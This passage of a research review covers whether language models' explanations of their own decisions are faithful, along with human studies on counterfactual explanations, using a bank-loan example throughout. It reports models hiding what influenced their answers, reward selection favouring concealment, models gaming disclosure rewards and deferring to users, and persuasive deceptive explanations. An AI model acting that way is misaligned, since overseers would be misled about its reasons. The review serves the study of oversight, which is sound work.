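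The normalised gain also falls if a model becomes easier to predict without explanations but no easier to predict with them. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that one form of training raised accuracy without explanations from 73.0 to 78.5 percent. If accuracy with explanations were 82 percent both before and after training, the normalised gain would drop from 33 to 16 percent, even though readers of the explanations would predict the model just as well. Comparisons between models should therefore include both accuracies as well as the gain.

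### Averages and incentives

Explanations can help on average but make predictions worse in some areas. The normalised gain was 42.8 percent on diabetes cases but 6.0 percent on the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's score was −30.4 percent. The researchers also tested questions about social stereotypes, where the gain was 9.4 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 percent for Gemma 3 27B. A bank could not infer from the diabetes result that its model's explanations were reliable for loans, let alone for a particular refusal. It could run the same test on its past applications and look separately at the groups and decisions it worries about most.

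None of these tests gave the models a reason to mislead. Siegel and colleagues point out that on ordinary common-sense questions, an accurate model probably has no conflict between giving an explanation that people approve of and giving a faithful one. The conflict arises when the model's real reason is one that people would reject. If the bank had trained its model to avoid mentioning postcodes but still rewarded it for accurate predictions, the model might use postcodes but mention only savings in its explanations. Those explanations could still help predictors in most cases, because savings would also affect the model's decisions, and the average gain would not reveal that postcodes had been left out.

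## Training models to report what influenced them

Mayne and colleagues pointed out that ordinary training never rewards a language model for predicting its own answers in another context. Developers reward good answers and explanations that people like. A reward model, a second model used in place of human judges, does much of the scoring. Its only inputs are the question and the response, which don't show which parts of the question the answer depended on.

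Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, show how this can favour concealment. They gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra problems and a "math book" that contained the solution, but told it not to use the solution. When they replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, accuracy fell by 18.1 percentage points, so the model had been using the original. But the share of responses that admitted using the provided solution differed by only 1.6 points between the two versions. The reward model generally gave correct answers a high score, but a lower one if they mentioned using the solution.

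The researchers then had the model write 16 responses to each problem and kept the one with the highest reward. Accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 percent, and admissions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent. The benefit of having the solution shrank slightly, so these results do not show that the model used it more. A second task, in which the model had to choose a male or female pronoun without relying on stereotypes about a profession, gives clearer evidence. The same selection method increased the effect of naming the profession from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while admissions rose only from 23.3 to 30.3 percent.

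Changing the input also provides the signal that ordinary training lacks. If removing the solution from the input changes the answer, the answer depended on the solution, and an explanation that omits it is misleading. Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model the result of this test along with the response, which reduced misleading explanations. Nobody has to label the model's reasons by hand, because the label comes from comparing two runs of the model.

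### Models trained to describe their own decisions

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own behaviour. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response to a prompt would be, then checked the prediction by running the prompt in a separate context. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself changed too. But the models failed on long outputs, such as stories, and for some properties GPT-4o did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

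Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to report how heavily they weigh each attribute of a choice. Such weights are closer to the bank's formula, and more useful to a loan reviewer than the second character of a response. The researchers invented 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights for five attributes. From examples that never stated the weights, GPT-4o learned to choose as these characters would. When the researchers asked it for the weights, its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights they estimated from its choices. The correlation was 0.10 for the original GPT-4o, which had not learned these preferences, so general knowledge about condos explains little of the result.

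The researchers then trained GPT-4o on correct reports for half of the characters. The correlation rose to 0.74 for the other half, and from 0.46 to 0.71 for new characters whose preferences they had never trained into the model. In the loan example, the model would report that a dollar of savings counts five times as much as a dollar of salary. Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices of this kind, and they leave open whether the models examine themselves or just acquire a habit of reporting their weights accurately.

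In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, what the new answer would be. It got both parts right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent before training. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same task, predicted Qwen's answers only 58.1 percent of the time. This suggests that a model has an advantage in explaining itself, although Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict each other.

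In all three experiments, someone has to know which influence to ask about. A reviewer who doesn't suspect that the bank's model relies on safety deposit boxes won't ask about them. An overseer therefore also needs the model to mention influences in its explanations without being asked.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to disclose influences in the reasoning they write before answering. The method has five steps:

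1. Make pairs of questions. One version contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the other does not.
2. Run the model on each version separately.
3. Test the reasoning. A simulator, which is another language model, reads the model's reasoning and answer for the version with the cue and predicts its answer to the version without it. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
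4. Rewrite reasoning that fails. An untrained copy of the model gets both questions and both answers. If the cue changed the answer, the copy first argues for the answer the model gives without the cue, then states that it will change its answer because of the cue. If the cue made no difference, it states that instead. It tries up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model to prefer the faithful reasoning to the unfaithful reasoning.

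The last step uses a contrastive loss, a quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. Apart from a tiny constant, it is

loss = −R × log p(faithful text) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(unfaithful text)),

where each text includes the reasoning and the answer, and p is the probability that the model would write it. The loss falls as the faithful text becomes more likely and the unfaithful text less likely. R is a weight that increases to 5 if the reasoning corrects a prediction that the simulator would otherwise get wrong, or spoils one that it would get right. The researchers repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to six rounds.

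One test question describes a woman who ate the last donut after her husband had said he was saving it for the morning. It asks whether this was morally unacceptable, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b mentioned the user's opinion in its reasoning, but it justified answering no by calling the offence minor and did not disclose that the opinion had influenced it. After training, it argued that the answer was yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The model still adopts the user's answer, but a reader can now tell that it would have answered yes without the user's opinion. Hase and Potts aim only for this disclosure and do not try to stop the model from following cues.

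They measure success with a score that combines two rates:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared).

A simulator that never predicts that a cue influenced an answer scores 0, even when cues rarely matter. On general-knowledge exam questions, training raised the score for gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points. These are points on the combined score, although the paper's summary calls them accuracy points. On questions about entailment, ethics and law, the gains ranged from 31 to 48 points. For entailment, the simulator detected 12 percent of influenced answers before training and 87 percent afterwards, with fewer than 3 percent false alarms.

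Training raised Qwen3-235B's score by 36 points, while the best of four prompts, which told the model exactly how the test worked, raised it by 11. Rewriting also worked better than reinforcement learning alone, in which the model writes several versions and training favours the successful ones. The score reached 78 percent in two hours with rewriting, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten hours to reach the same level. On cues the model had not seen in training, it scored 81 percent with rewriting and about 67 percent with reinforcement learning alone.

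### Where the training helped little

The gains were far smaller when a language model generated more general changes to the question. In one pair, the original text describes a man with a backpack looking at white objects on the ground, and the model answers that this does not imply he is hiking. The changed text puts him on a mountain trail. Before training, the model's reasoning included the possibility that he might be on a street, so the simulator wrongly predicted that the trail would change the answer. After training, the reasoning included the possibility that he could just be standing, and the simulator predicted correctly.

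Simulator accuracy rose by about 2 points across such pairs, but not all of the gain came from better reasoning. On two of four datasets, accuracy rose because the answers became easier to predict, even for a simulator that did not see the reasoning. Accuracy did not rise on the general-knowledge questions. Training on cues did not improve performance on general changes, or vice versa.

A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests a reason. They put the cue in the second question instead of the first, so the model had to explain in advance how it would respond to a cue it had not seen, and could only guess which cue to discuss. A model that receives a loan application similarly cannot describe its response to every possible change and does not know which one the reviewer has in mind.

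Training also helped little with cues that count against an answer, such as a hidden comment that marks an option as incorrect. These cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers almost as often as cues in favour of an answer (18 percent of the time compared with 22). Training raised the score from 34 to 72 percent for cues in favour, but only from 53 to 57 percent for cues against, even though the researchers trained the model on these same cues and it learned the training examples perfectly. They suspect the cause is language models' known difficulty with negation. A bank could have the same problem, because many facts that matter in lending, such as a bankruptcy, count against approval.

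### Rewarding a mention only when it is true

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a simpler reward that needs no simulator. They insert a word or phrase into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. The model then explains its answer to the edited question, and the reward is

1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and the insertion changed the answer,
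1 if it does neither,
0 otherwise.

One example inserts "secretly" before "stayed late" in the sentence "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report." If the insertion changes the model's answer about Jordan's motive from being helpful to taking credit, its explanation should mention the secrecy. The model writes 16 explanations for each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Half of the insertions in the data change the answer, so a model that always or never mentions them gets a reward only half the time.

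The researchers trained two small models, once with random words and once with opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." The table gives the correlation between influence and mention, first on new examples from the training tasks and then on held-out tasks.

| Model and insertion | Training tasks, before | Training tasks, after | Held-out tasks, before | Held-out tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
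| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

If half of the insertions matter and the model errs equally often in both directions, a correlation of 0.66 means that it is right about 83 percent of the time. A correlation of 0.07 means about 54 percent, barely better than chance. The 0.69 on held-out tasks comes from one model and one kind of insertion. Opinions come in a few fixed phrasings, so a model can learn to look for them anywhere, while a random word could be any word in the question.

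Skill at reporting one kind of insertion hardly carried over to the other. Cheah and colleagues emphasise a correlation of 0.18 for Llama when it was trained on random words and tested on opinions. In their results table, however, 0.18 is the correlation for training on opinions and testing on random words, and the correlation for the direction they describe is only 0.06. Their suggestion that the model learned a general rule about disclosure therefore has little support.

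They also tried supervised training, in which the model sees the correct answer to a yes-or-no question about whether an insertion changed its decision. For opinions, this raised the correlation between Qwen's predictions and the true influence from −0.05 to 0.59. But when asked to explain their decisions, the supervised models still did not disclose the influences, and often claimed that the inserted word had no effect. Answering correctly about a named influence and mentioning it in an explanation seem to be separate skills, at least in models of this size. Li and colleagues' success with direct questions therefore does not show that their trained model would mention the hint without being asked about it.

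### Do models learn to satisfy the test?

Any reward for explanations can teach a model to write whatever earns the reward, accurate or not. The easiest way to exploit it would be to report every cue as an influence. Hase and Potts use a score that penalises this, and their model's low rate of false alarms shows that it did not do so. The model also learned to disclose cues it had not seen in training. Training a smaller model on exam questions nearly tripled its score on medical questions, from 25 to 72 percent.

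However, the trained reasoning closely follows the script in the rewriting instructions. In the donut response, the model argues for one answer, says it will defer to the user, and gives the other. The test confirms that the model would have answered differently without the cue, but not that it reached its answer by forming an independent judgment and then deferring. A reviewer should read a model's statement that it deferred as a counterfactual, not as a description of the steps it took.

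Cheah and colleagues checked for two other tricks, writing less to avoid mentioning anything irrelevant and copying the question to be sure of including the inserted word. Explanations became shorter, especially those that did not mention the insertion, but copying did not increase noticeably in the correct disclosures. Shorter explanations may leave out context that an overseer needs.

Their method of detecting mentions can also fail in a subtler way, because it only looks for forms of the inserted word. In one example, a colleague's opinion changed Qwen's answer about whether a cyclist was fixing his bike. The trained model gave an ordinary argument for the new answer and added that the colleague's answer was correct. This explanation earned the full reward, although it did not say that the opinion had changed the answer. In another example, the inserted word was "educated", and an explanation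 that discussed people's "education level" earned no reward.

A model could also earn the reward by changing its decisions to fit its explanations. In Counterfactual Simulation Training, the model reasons before it answers, so any change to the reasoning may affect the answer. The reward adds to this risk. Reasoning usually helps the simulator most when a cue has changed the answer, so giving these cases extra weight also teaches the model to follow cues. Hase and Potts found that weights above 5 could increase the influence of cues, while a weight of 5 kept it roughly constant in large models. They also trained the model on its own answers to questions without cues, to keep those answers stable.

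Their checks suggest that most of the gain on cues came from the reasoning. A simulator that saw only the answers did no better after training, and the model's accuracy on the tasks usually changed by no more than 1 or 2 points. But these are averages, and the cues could affect different answers after training even if they affect the same share of them. Comparing each answer before and after training would show whether this happened.

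The risk is harder to assess in Cheah and colleagues' study. They recorded which insertions changed the original model's answers and kept using those records as training changed the model. They acknowledge that the trained model's decisions may have drifted towards the old records, which would raise the correlation without better disclosure. They did not measure any drift or its effect on accuracy. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final evaluation uses the original model's decisions or the trained model's. If it uses the original's, some of the explanations may be faithful to the original model but not to the trained one.

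Li and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the original model unchanged and training a copy to explain it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) similarly trains a separate explainer for a fixed reward model. It strengthens or weakens the features that an explanation names, checks how the reward changes, and uses the results as training feedback. A bank could likewise use one model to decide on loan applications and a trained copy to explain the decisions. The copy's explanations could still be wrong, but training it could not change any loan decisions.

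Li and colleagues suggest deliberately changing a model's decisions to match its explanations when those explanations describe how the model ought to behave. If the bank's model generates the explanation that postcodes don't affect its decisions, training it to ignore postcodes would be an improvement. The explanation would still be false for last year's refusals, so an overseer investigating those refusals needs the earlier version of the model. Li and colleagues also warn that overseers may rely too much on models' descriptions of themselves, and recommend checking these descriptions with experiments when the stakes are high.

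### What input edits cannot teach

Tests that check explanations against a changed question alter the text the model receives and reward statements about how the model responds to that text. Suppose the bank uses Counterfactual Simulation Training on loan applications and changes one entry at a time. If the applicant's salary is changed to $85,000 and her savings stay at $25,000, her score is $210,000 and the model refuses her. Training would therefore reward an explanation that leads a reader to expect a refusal at $85,000. That explanation is correct about the form, but an actual raise to $85,000 would also increase her savings enough for the model to approve her. Improving this kind of training would make the model more accurate about the form without improving its advice to her.

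The bank could instead use a causal model to create the pairs, so that every change in salary also changed savings. The reward would then favour explanations that predict the effects of a raise, to the extent that the bank's savings equation is right. None of these studies created pairs this way.

The choice of training edits also limits what a model learns to disclose about itself. The cues in these experiments are remarks that suggest an answer, whereas a safety deposit box is an ordinary entry on a form. Relying on the box is more like the general changes, for which training helped little. The bank would therefore probably have to include the box among its training edits, which would require it to already suspect that the box influenced decisions. Training on postcode edits could teach the model to mention a favoured postcode whenever the postcode decided the outcome, but not which group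 tends to live there, because editing a form reveals nothing about who lives where.

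## What people conclude from counterfactual explanations

An explanation that is accurate about the form can still leave its reader with a false belief about the world or about the model. For example, a reviewer at the bank who learns that the model would have approved a refused applicant if she had rented a safety deposit box may wrongly conclude that renting a box makes people more likely to repay. A reviewer who reads "Had your savings been $30,000, you would have been approved" may think that the model approves everyone with $30,000 in savings. But it would refuse somebody with those savings and a salary of $40,000, whose score is only $190,000.

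These errors harm oversight in different ways. A reviewer who thinks that boxes make people reliable will no longer see the box as an improper basis for a decision, while one who misjudges how far the savings figure applies will wrongly predict the model's next decisions.

Researchers test for false beliefs about the world by asking people what they would advise someone to do, and for false beliefs about the model by asking people to predict its answers to new cases. Both tests are scarce. *Imaginative Thought* (2026) counts several hundred algorithms that generate counterfactual explanations, but *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on such explanations, of which only 21 percent included any test with users.

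### Office plants and higher pay

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether such explanations give people false beliefs about the world. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. A control group of 30 heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system had used a number of factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000 a year. The remaining 32 also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

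Of the nine factors, an advanced degree and the choice between the public and private sectors can plausibly affect pay. Owning an office plant or a smart watch seems irrelevant. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one. The other two were hours of sleep and frequent skiing trips.

For each factor, people answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100:

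- Would they expect employees with this factor to have a higher salary?
- How confident were they in that answer?
- Would they recommend that Tom adopt it in the hope of increasing his salary?

The first question is about prediction and the last is about cause, so someone could reasonably expect penthouse tenants to be well paid without advising Tom to rent a penthouse to earn more.

People who read the explanations were more willing to recommend the changes than people in the other two groups. But they did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than did people who saw only the AI's prediction. The explanations therefore seem to have affected what people would recommend, but not how informative they thought the factors were. The groups differed in their advice on the factors where a recommendation is harder to justify, but not significantly on a degree or the choice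 of sector, which even the control group tended to recommend.

The effect was small: the group people were in accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in their answers (η² = 0.03). Tešić and Hahn concluded that their first experiment had too few participants and ran a second with 271 people in six groups. Half of the groups also read a note. The version for people who received explanations said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor's correlation with salary "does not mean" it causes higher salary, and that the explanations were about these correlations too.

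Without the note, people who saw explanations were again more willing to recommend the changes than people who saw only the prediction. Adding the note significantly reduced this willingness, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. The note had no significant effect on any other answer or group.

This is encouraging, but the note had a page to itself, and people saw a reminder before they answered the questions. A less prominent note, such as a line at the bottom of a refusal letter, might have less effect. The note also seems to have lowered recommendations for nearly all the factors, so it may have made people more cautious in general without helping them distinguish causes from signs.

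The question about recommendations also measures causal belief indirectly. In the story, people come across the AI while looking for ways to help Tom, so they might take an explanation about office plants as a tip. Someone could recommend a plant because it is cheap and might help, without believing that plants raise salaries.

Tom's case differs from the loan applicant's because the AI only predicts Tom's salary, so changing the prediction would not earn him anything. The bank's model decides who gets a loan, and renting a box would change its decision. If the bank used the same note, an applicant might wrongly infer that renting a box would make no difference to the decision, when it only makes no difference to her ability to repay.

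### Predicting the system's next decision

Warren and colleagues tested what people learn about a system from explanations of its decisions. Their 127 participants used a simulated app that determines whether somebody is over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on units of alcohol, weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the person has a full stomach. Participants first judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also read counterfactual explanations, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another read causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without seeing answers or explanations.

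The table gives accuracy across both parts, along with total scores on questionnaires about satisfaction and trust.

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions by 4.6 percentage points compared with no explanation, a significant but modest difference. They did not improve predictions significantly more than causal explanations did, but people found them clearly more satisfying and trustworthy. Warren and colleagues worry that explanations can make people feel better about a system without giving them insight into it. In their experiment, however, people who read counterfactuals did not trust the app significantly more than people who read no explanation. The gap between counterfactual and causal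 explanations was larger, partly because people rated causal explanations low.

Between the first and second parts, people improved with practice on cases about gender and stomach fullness, which each have two possible values, but not on cases about units, weight or duration. This happened whichever explanation they had read. Someone who knows that one more unit put John over the limit still knows little about the limit for a heavier person who drank for longer. Salary and savings are also numbers with many possible values, so a reviewer may find it hard to learn how a lending model behaves from a series of individual refusals.

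Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared a similar app with one for an unfamiliar subject, whether a chemical was safe to handle. The second app was the alcohol app with different labels. For example, units of alcohol became pH, but the numbers stayed the same. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were for 16 cases, then were given 16 new cases without explanations.

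Celar and Byrne ran four experiments. In two, participants predicted what the app would decide. In the other two, they imagined that the details were their own and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. The app was always right in the first two experiments and always wrong in the last two. Celar and Byrne report 731 participants in total, although the four samples add up to 720. The table shows how often people's answers matched the app's, with the better kind of explanation in the last two columns.

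| App and task | People | Match, alcohol | Match, chemicals | Rated more helpful | Closer match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, predict the app | 177 | 66% | 56% | Counterfactual | No difference |
| Right, decide for oneself | 173 | 63% | 57% | No significant difference | Counterfactual |
| Wrong, predict the app | 184 | 42% | 52% | No difference | No difference |
| Wrong, decide for oneself | 186 | 43% | 53% | No significant difference | No difference |

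In the first row, as in Warren and colleagues' findings, people considered counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones but predicted the app's decisions equally well after either. A bank that asked its reviewers which explanations they found helpful would therefore not learn which ones helped them predict the model's decisions.

People who had studied 16 decisions about chemicals, each with an explanation, predicted the next ones only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Their scores were low partly because all the cases were close to the legal limit.

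An interval explanation is a newer kind of counterfactual that gives a range for each feature instead of one value. For the loan applicant, it might show that the model would have approved any combination of a salary from $75,000 to $90,000 and savings from $30,000 to $40,000. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared interval explanations with ordinary single-point counterfactuals, feature importance scores, and no explanation. The 236 participants estimated house prices with help from an AI model.

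When people could see the AI's prediction and an interval explanation, their estimates of the true price were significantly more accurate than those of people without explanations. Single-point counterfactuals did not produce a significant improvement. The researchers then removed the predictions and explanations and asked people what the AI would predict for new houses. No group did significantly better than another.

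Röber and colleagues nevertheless conclude that interval explanations clearly improve understanding of the model. They base this on people estimating a house's true price more accurately, but the true price is a fact about the house, not the model. The more direct test of understanding the model showed no benefit. They also describe intervals as superior to the other explanations, but found no significant differences between the kinds of explanation.

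### Learning what to do

People may learn to act well without learning to describe the system. In Celar and Byrne's second experiment, participants' decisions matched the app's more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones. Celar and Byrne suggest that people engage more with counterfactuals when making their own decisions.

However, the advantage was small and uneven. Counterfactual explanations led to clearly better decisions on eight of the 16 cases, and causal explanations on six. Explanations helped more when they mentioned the bad outcome. This favored the counterfactual when a person was under the limit (he would have been over it on an empty stomach) and the causal explanation when he was over it (he had drunk on an empty stomach). If the same were true of lending, a counterfactual might not be the best way to explain a refusal, because it describes the approval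 that did not happen.

Research with a computer game supports the opposite conclusion. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), players fed a pack of imaginary aliens leaves from five plants. The pack grew or shrank depending on how good its diet was, according to a rule the players did not know. After every second round, players saw which choices would have led to better results.

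Later research compared such advice with information about what would have made the result worse. In AIhub's *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), Kuhl reports that players who were told what would have been better eventually outperformed those who were told what would have been worse, those who were told both, and those who received no explanations. They were also better at identifying the relevant plants than players who were told what would have been worse. These results may differ from Celar and Byrne's because the game rewards finding improvements, while the driving decision is mainly about avoiding danger.

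The 2022 experiment tested whether people learn more from realistic counterfactuals. One group saw the nearest counterfactual, and the other saw only combinations of plants that appeared in the model's training data. The researchers expected the second group to learn more. Of the 100 people recruited, 74 passed the quality checks. Among them, those who saw the nearest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two of 12 rounds. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that smaller changes are easier to compare with one's own choice. Participants could not know which alien diets were realistic, so this result may not apply to lending, where a reviewer would notice an unrealistic applicant.

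When asked which plants mattered, the more successful players did no better than the other group, and no better than chance. The two groups rated the explanations as equally useful. A test of whether reviewers understand a model should therefore have them make decisions or predictions, as well as ask them how they think the model works.

### When the system is wrong

An overseer has to notice wrong decisions. In Celar and Byrne's last two experiments, the app always gave the opposite of the correct answer, with an explanation to match, such as that drinking less would have put someone over the limit. People judged these explanations less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, presumably because they knew enough about drinking to see that something was wrong. Counterfactual and causal explanations did not differ significantly in how helpful people found them or in how closely people's answers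 matched the app's.

Knowing the subject did not help people predict the faulty app's answers. After they saw 16 examples of its wrong decisions about alcohol, their predictions were right only 42 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. They seem to have predicted the correct answer rather than the app's. They were also more confident about alcohol than about chemicals. A loan officer who knows lending well could recognise that a refusal is wrong and still expect the model to judge the next applicant sensibly.

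Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, studied whether explanations stop people from following wrong advice. Seven therapists, averaging almost 13 years' experience, and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors exercising and assessed their movements. They first gave their own assessment, then saw the AI's and could change their answer. One display showed which features had mattered most to the AI. The other added counterfactual explanations in words. People judged eight cases with each display, and the AI was wrong on five of them.

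With counterfactuals, therapists agreed with wrong output 11 fewer times and laypeople 28 fewer times. Lee and Chew report these figures as 19 and 35 percent of all decisions. It is more informative to compare them with the number of decisions in which the AI was actually wrong, and to do the same for decisions in which it was right:

| Group | Fewer agreements when the AI was wrong | Fewer agreements when the AI was right |
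|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 of 35 (31%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Laypeople | 28 of 50 (56%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

With counterfactuals, laypeople became much more likely to reject the AI's output when it was wrong and only slightly more likely to reject it when it was right. The therapists rejected both more often, by nearly the same proportion. The counterfactuals seem to have made them less likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right, which helped because it was usually wrong. With so few participants, a handful of decisions could change these results.

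Another result suggests that the counts overstate the benefit. When the AI was wrong, people scored lower than they had on their own first assessments. Laypeople's scores fell by 18.0 points out of 100 with the feature display and 14.0 with counterfactuals, while therapists' scores fell by 8.6 and 2.8 points. The four-point difference for laypeople is hard to reconcile with 28 fewer agreements in 50 decisions, unless their first assessments already differed from the AI's more often with counterfactuals.

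Participants gave the AI an average trust score of 74 out of 100 with the feature display and 45 with counterfactuals. The AI was right in 37.5 percent of cases, so Lee and Chew suggest that counterfactuals help people judge an AI's accuracy. But participants found the counterfactual display more frustrating and less useful, and took 75 seconds per case instead of 57. They may have trusted the AI less because they disliked the display, in which case they would also have given a low score to an AI that was nearly always right. Distinguishing these explanations would require repeating the experiment with an accurate system.

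In other studies, counterfactual explanations made people rely on the AI more. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan requests with different kinds of help from an AI. Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than other kinds, but relied on the AI more when they had them, particularly when its predictions were correct. In the house-price study by Röber and colleagues, interval explanations made people more likely to let the AI estimate the price. This was generally sensible, because people tended to make larger errors when they made the estimates themselves. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

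Whether more reliance is good depends on whether the AI is right in a given case. A reviewer who follows the AI more often will correct fewer of its mistakes, and one who follows it less often will overturn more of its correct decisions. Overseers therefore need explanations that reduce reliance more when the AI is wrong than when it is right, as counterfactuals may have done for the laypeople in Lee and Chew's study.

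### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Language models can write a fluent justification for almost any answer. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how such justifications affect people's beliefs about news headlines. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, completed sentences such as "This is true because" for both true and false headlines. An explanation counted as deceptive if it supported the wrong answer.

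The study's 589 participants rated how true each headline was on a scale from 1 to 5, saw the AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also read an explanation. The table shows how much the AI's wrong verdicts changed their ratings.

| Headline | Effect of a wrong verdict alone | Further effect of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False | +0.71 | +0.32 |
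| True | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The verdict alone caused most of the harm, but adding a supporting explanation increased that harm by more than 40 percent in both cases. Overseers may therefore be worse off reading a model's reasons for a wrong decision than seeing only the decision.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may be partly due to the rating scale. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point but down three.

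People who scored well on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers were not significantly less affected by wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. Explanations whose conclusions did not follow from their reasons were less persuasive. This offers limited protection, because a logically valid explanation can start from a false premise. For example, "The model refuses everyone with savings below $30,000, and hers are $25,000" is valid reasoning, but its first statement is false.

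These explanations gave reasons why a headline was true or false. They were not counterfactuals, and they did not identify what had determined the model's answer. They are still relevant to language models that explain their own decisions, because a model can cite general facts about lending to justify refusing a loan when the refusal depended on something else.

Arguments against the AI's answer can have the opposite effect. When users reported high trust in the AI, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) showed them counter-explanations, which reduced over-reliance and improved decisions in almost all the settings tested. A counterfactual that shows a reviewer how small a change would reverse the decision could have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test this.

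### Professional reviewers and self-generated counterfactuals

Most of these participants were members of the public, recruited online for sessions of half an hour or less. Professionals can also form false beliefs from an AI's output, even though they know more about their subject. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians used an AI system that wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment, then saw how patients recovered. In the first experiment the treatment worked equally well for everyone, and in the second it did not work at all. In both, the physicians gave the treatment more often to patients the AI had classified as sensitive, and judged it more effective for them. Earlier research had found the same error in the general population.

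The physicians kept this false belief about the world despite the contrary evidence in front of them. A loan officer is less able to correct such a belief, because the bank doesn't observe whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid.

The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) found that clinicians performed worse when an AI gave them incorrect advice. Whether the AI was correct and what clinicians already thought of AI had more consistent effects than the clinicians' expertise or the AI's explainability.

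*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026) compares counterfactual explanations with rules and with scores for each feature, using a real model that predicts whether a patient's condition will deteriorate. All three kinds of explanation increased clinicians' trust in the model and their understanding of it, and influenced which features they considered important for a patient's risk. That influence is useful if the model relies on causes or reliable signs of deterioration, but if it relies on something like a safety deposit box, the explanations would lead clinicians to consider the wrong features important.

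No published experiment seems to have tested how professional reviewers respond to counterfactuals that a language model generates about its own decisions. The closest studies involved other readers. Hong and Roth had people read GPT-4's explanations and predict its answers to altered questions. They told participants to predict what a "robot" would answer, not what they themselves thought was correct. This may be hard to do, since people who saw the faulty alcohol app seem to have predicted the correct answer instead of the app's. *Show Me How* (2025) describes people using a chatbot to discuss counterfactual explanations. Novices seemed inclined to rely on it too much, while users who knew about the problems of language models were more cautious, but the researchers did not measure over-reliance directly.

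Some results from lay participants probably also apply to professional reviewers. Reviewers' ratings of an explanation are unlikely to show how well they can predict the model, since researchers found a mismatch between ratings and prediction across several tasks and kinds of explanation. Reviewers may also trust a persuasive reason for a wrong decision, although expertise should help when the reason contradicts something they know. Effect sizes are less likely to carry over, because a professional sees thousands of cases, has to answer for mistakes, and may be able to run the model on a changed input, which no participant in these prediction tests could do.

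These experiments did not test how people respond when a correct decision comes with an invalid counterfactual, one whose suggested change would not alter the decision. Language models often produce such counterfactuals when they explain their own decisions. Warren and colleagues showed people only counterfactuals that did change the app's decision, and Celar and Byrne paired wrong explanations only with wrong decisions. A reviewer might easily accept an invalid counterfactual for a correct refusal, because nothing about the refusal would arouse suspicion.

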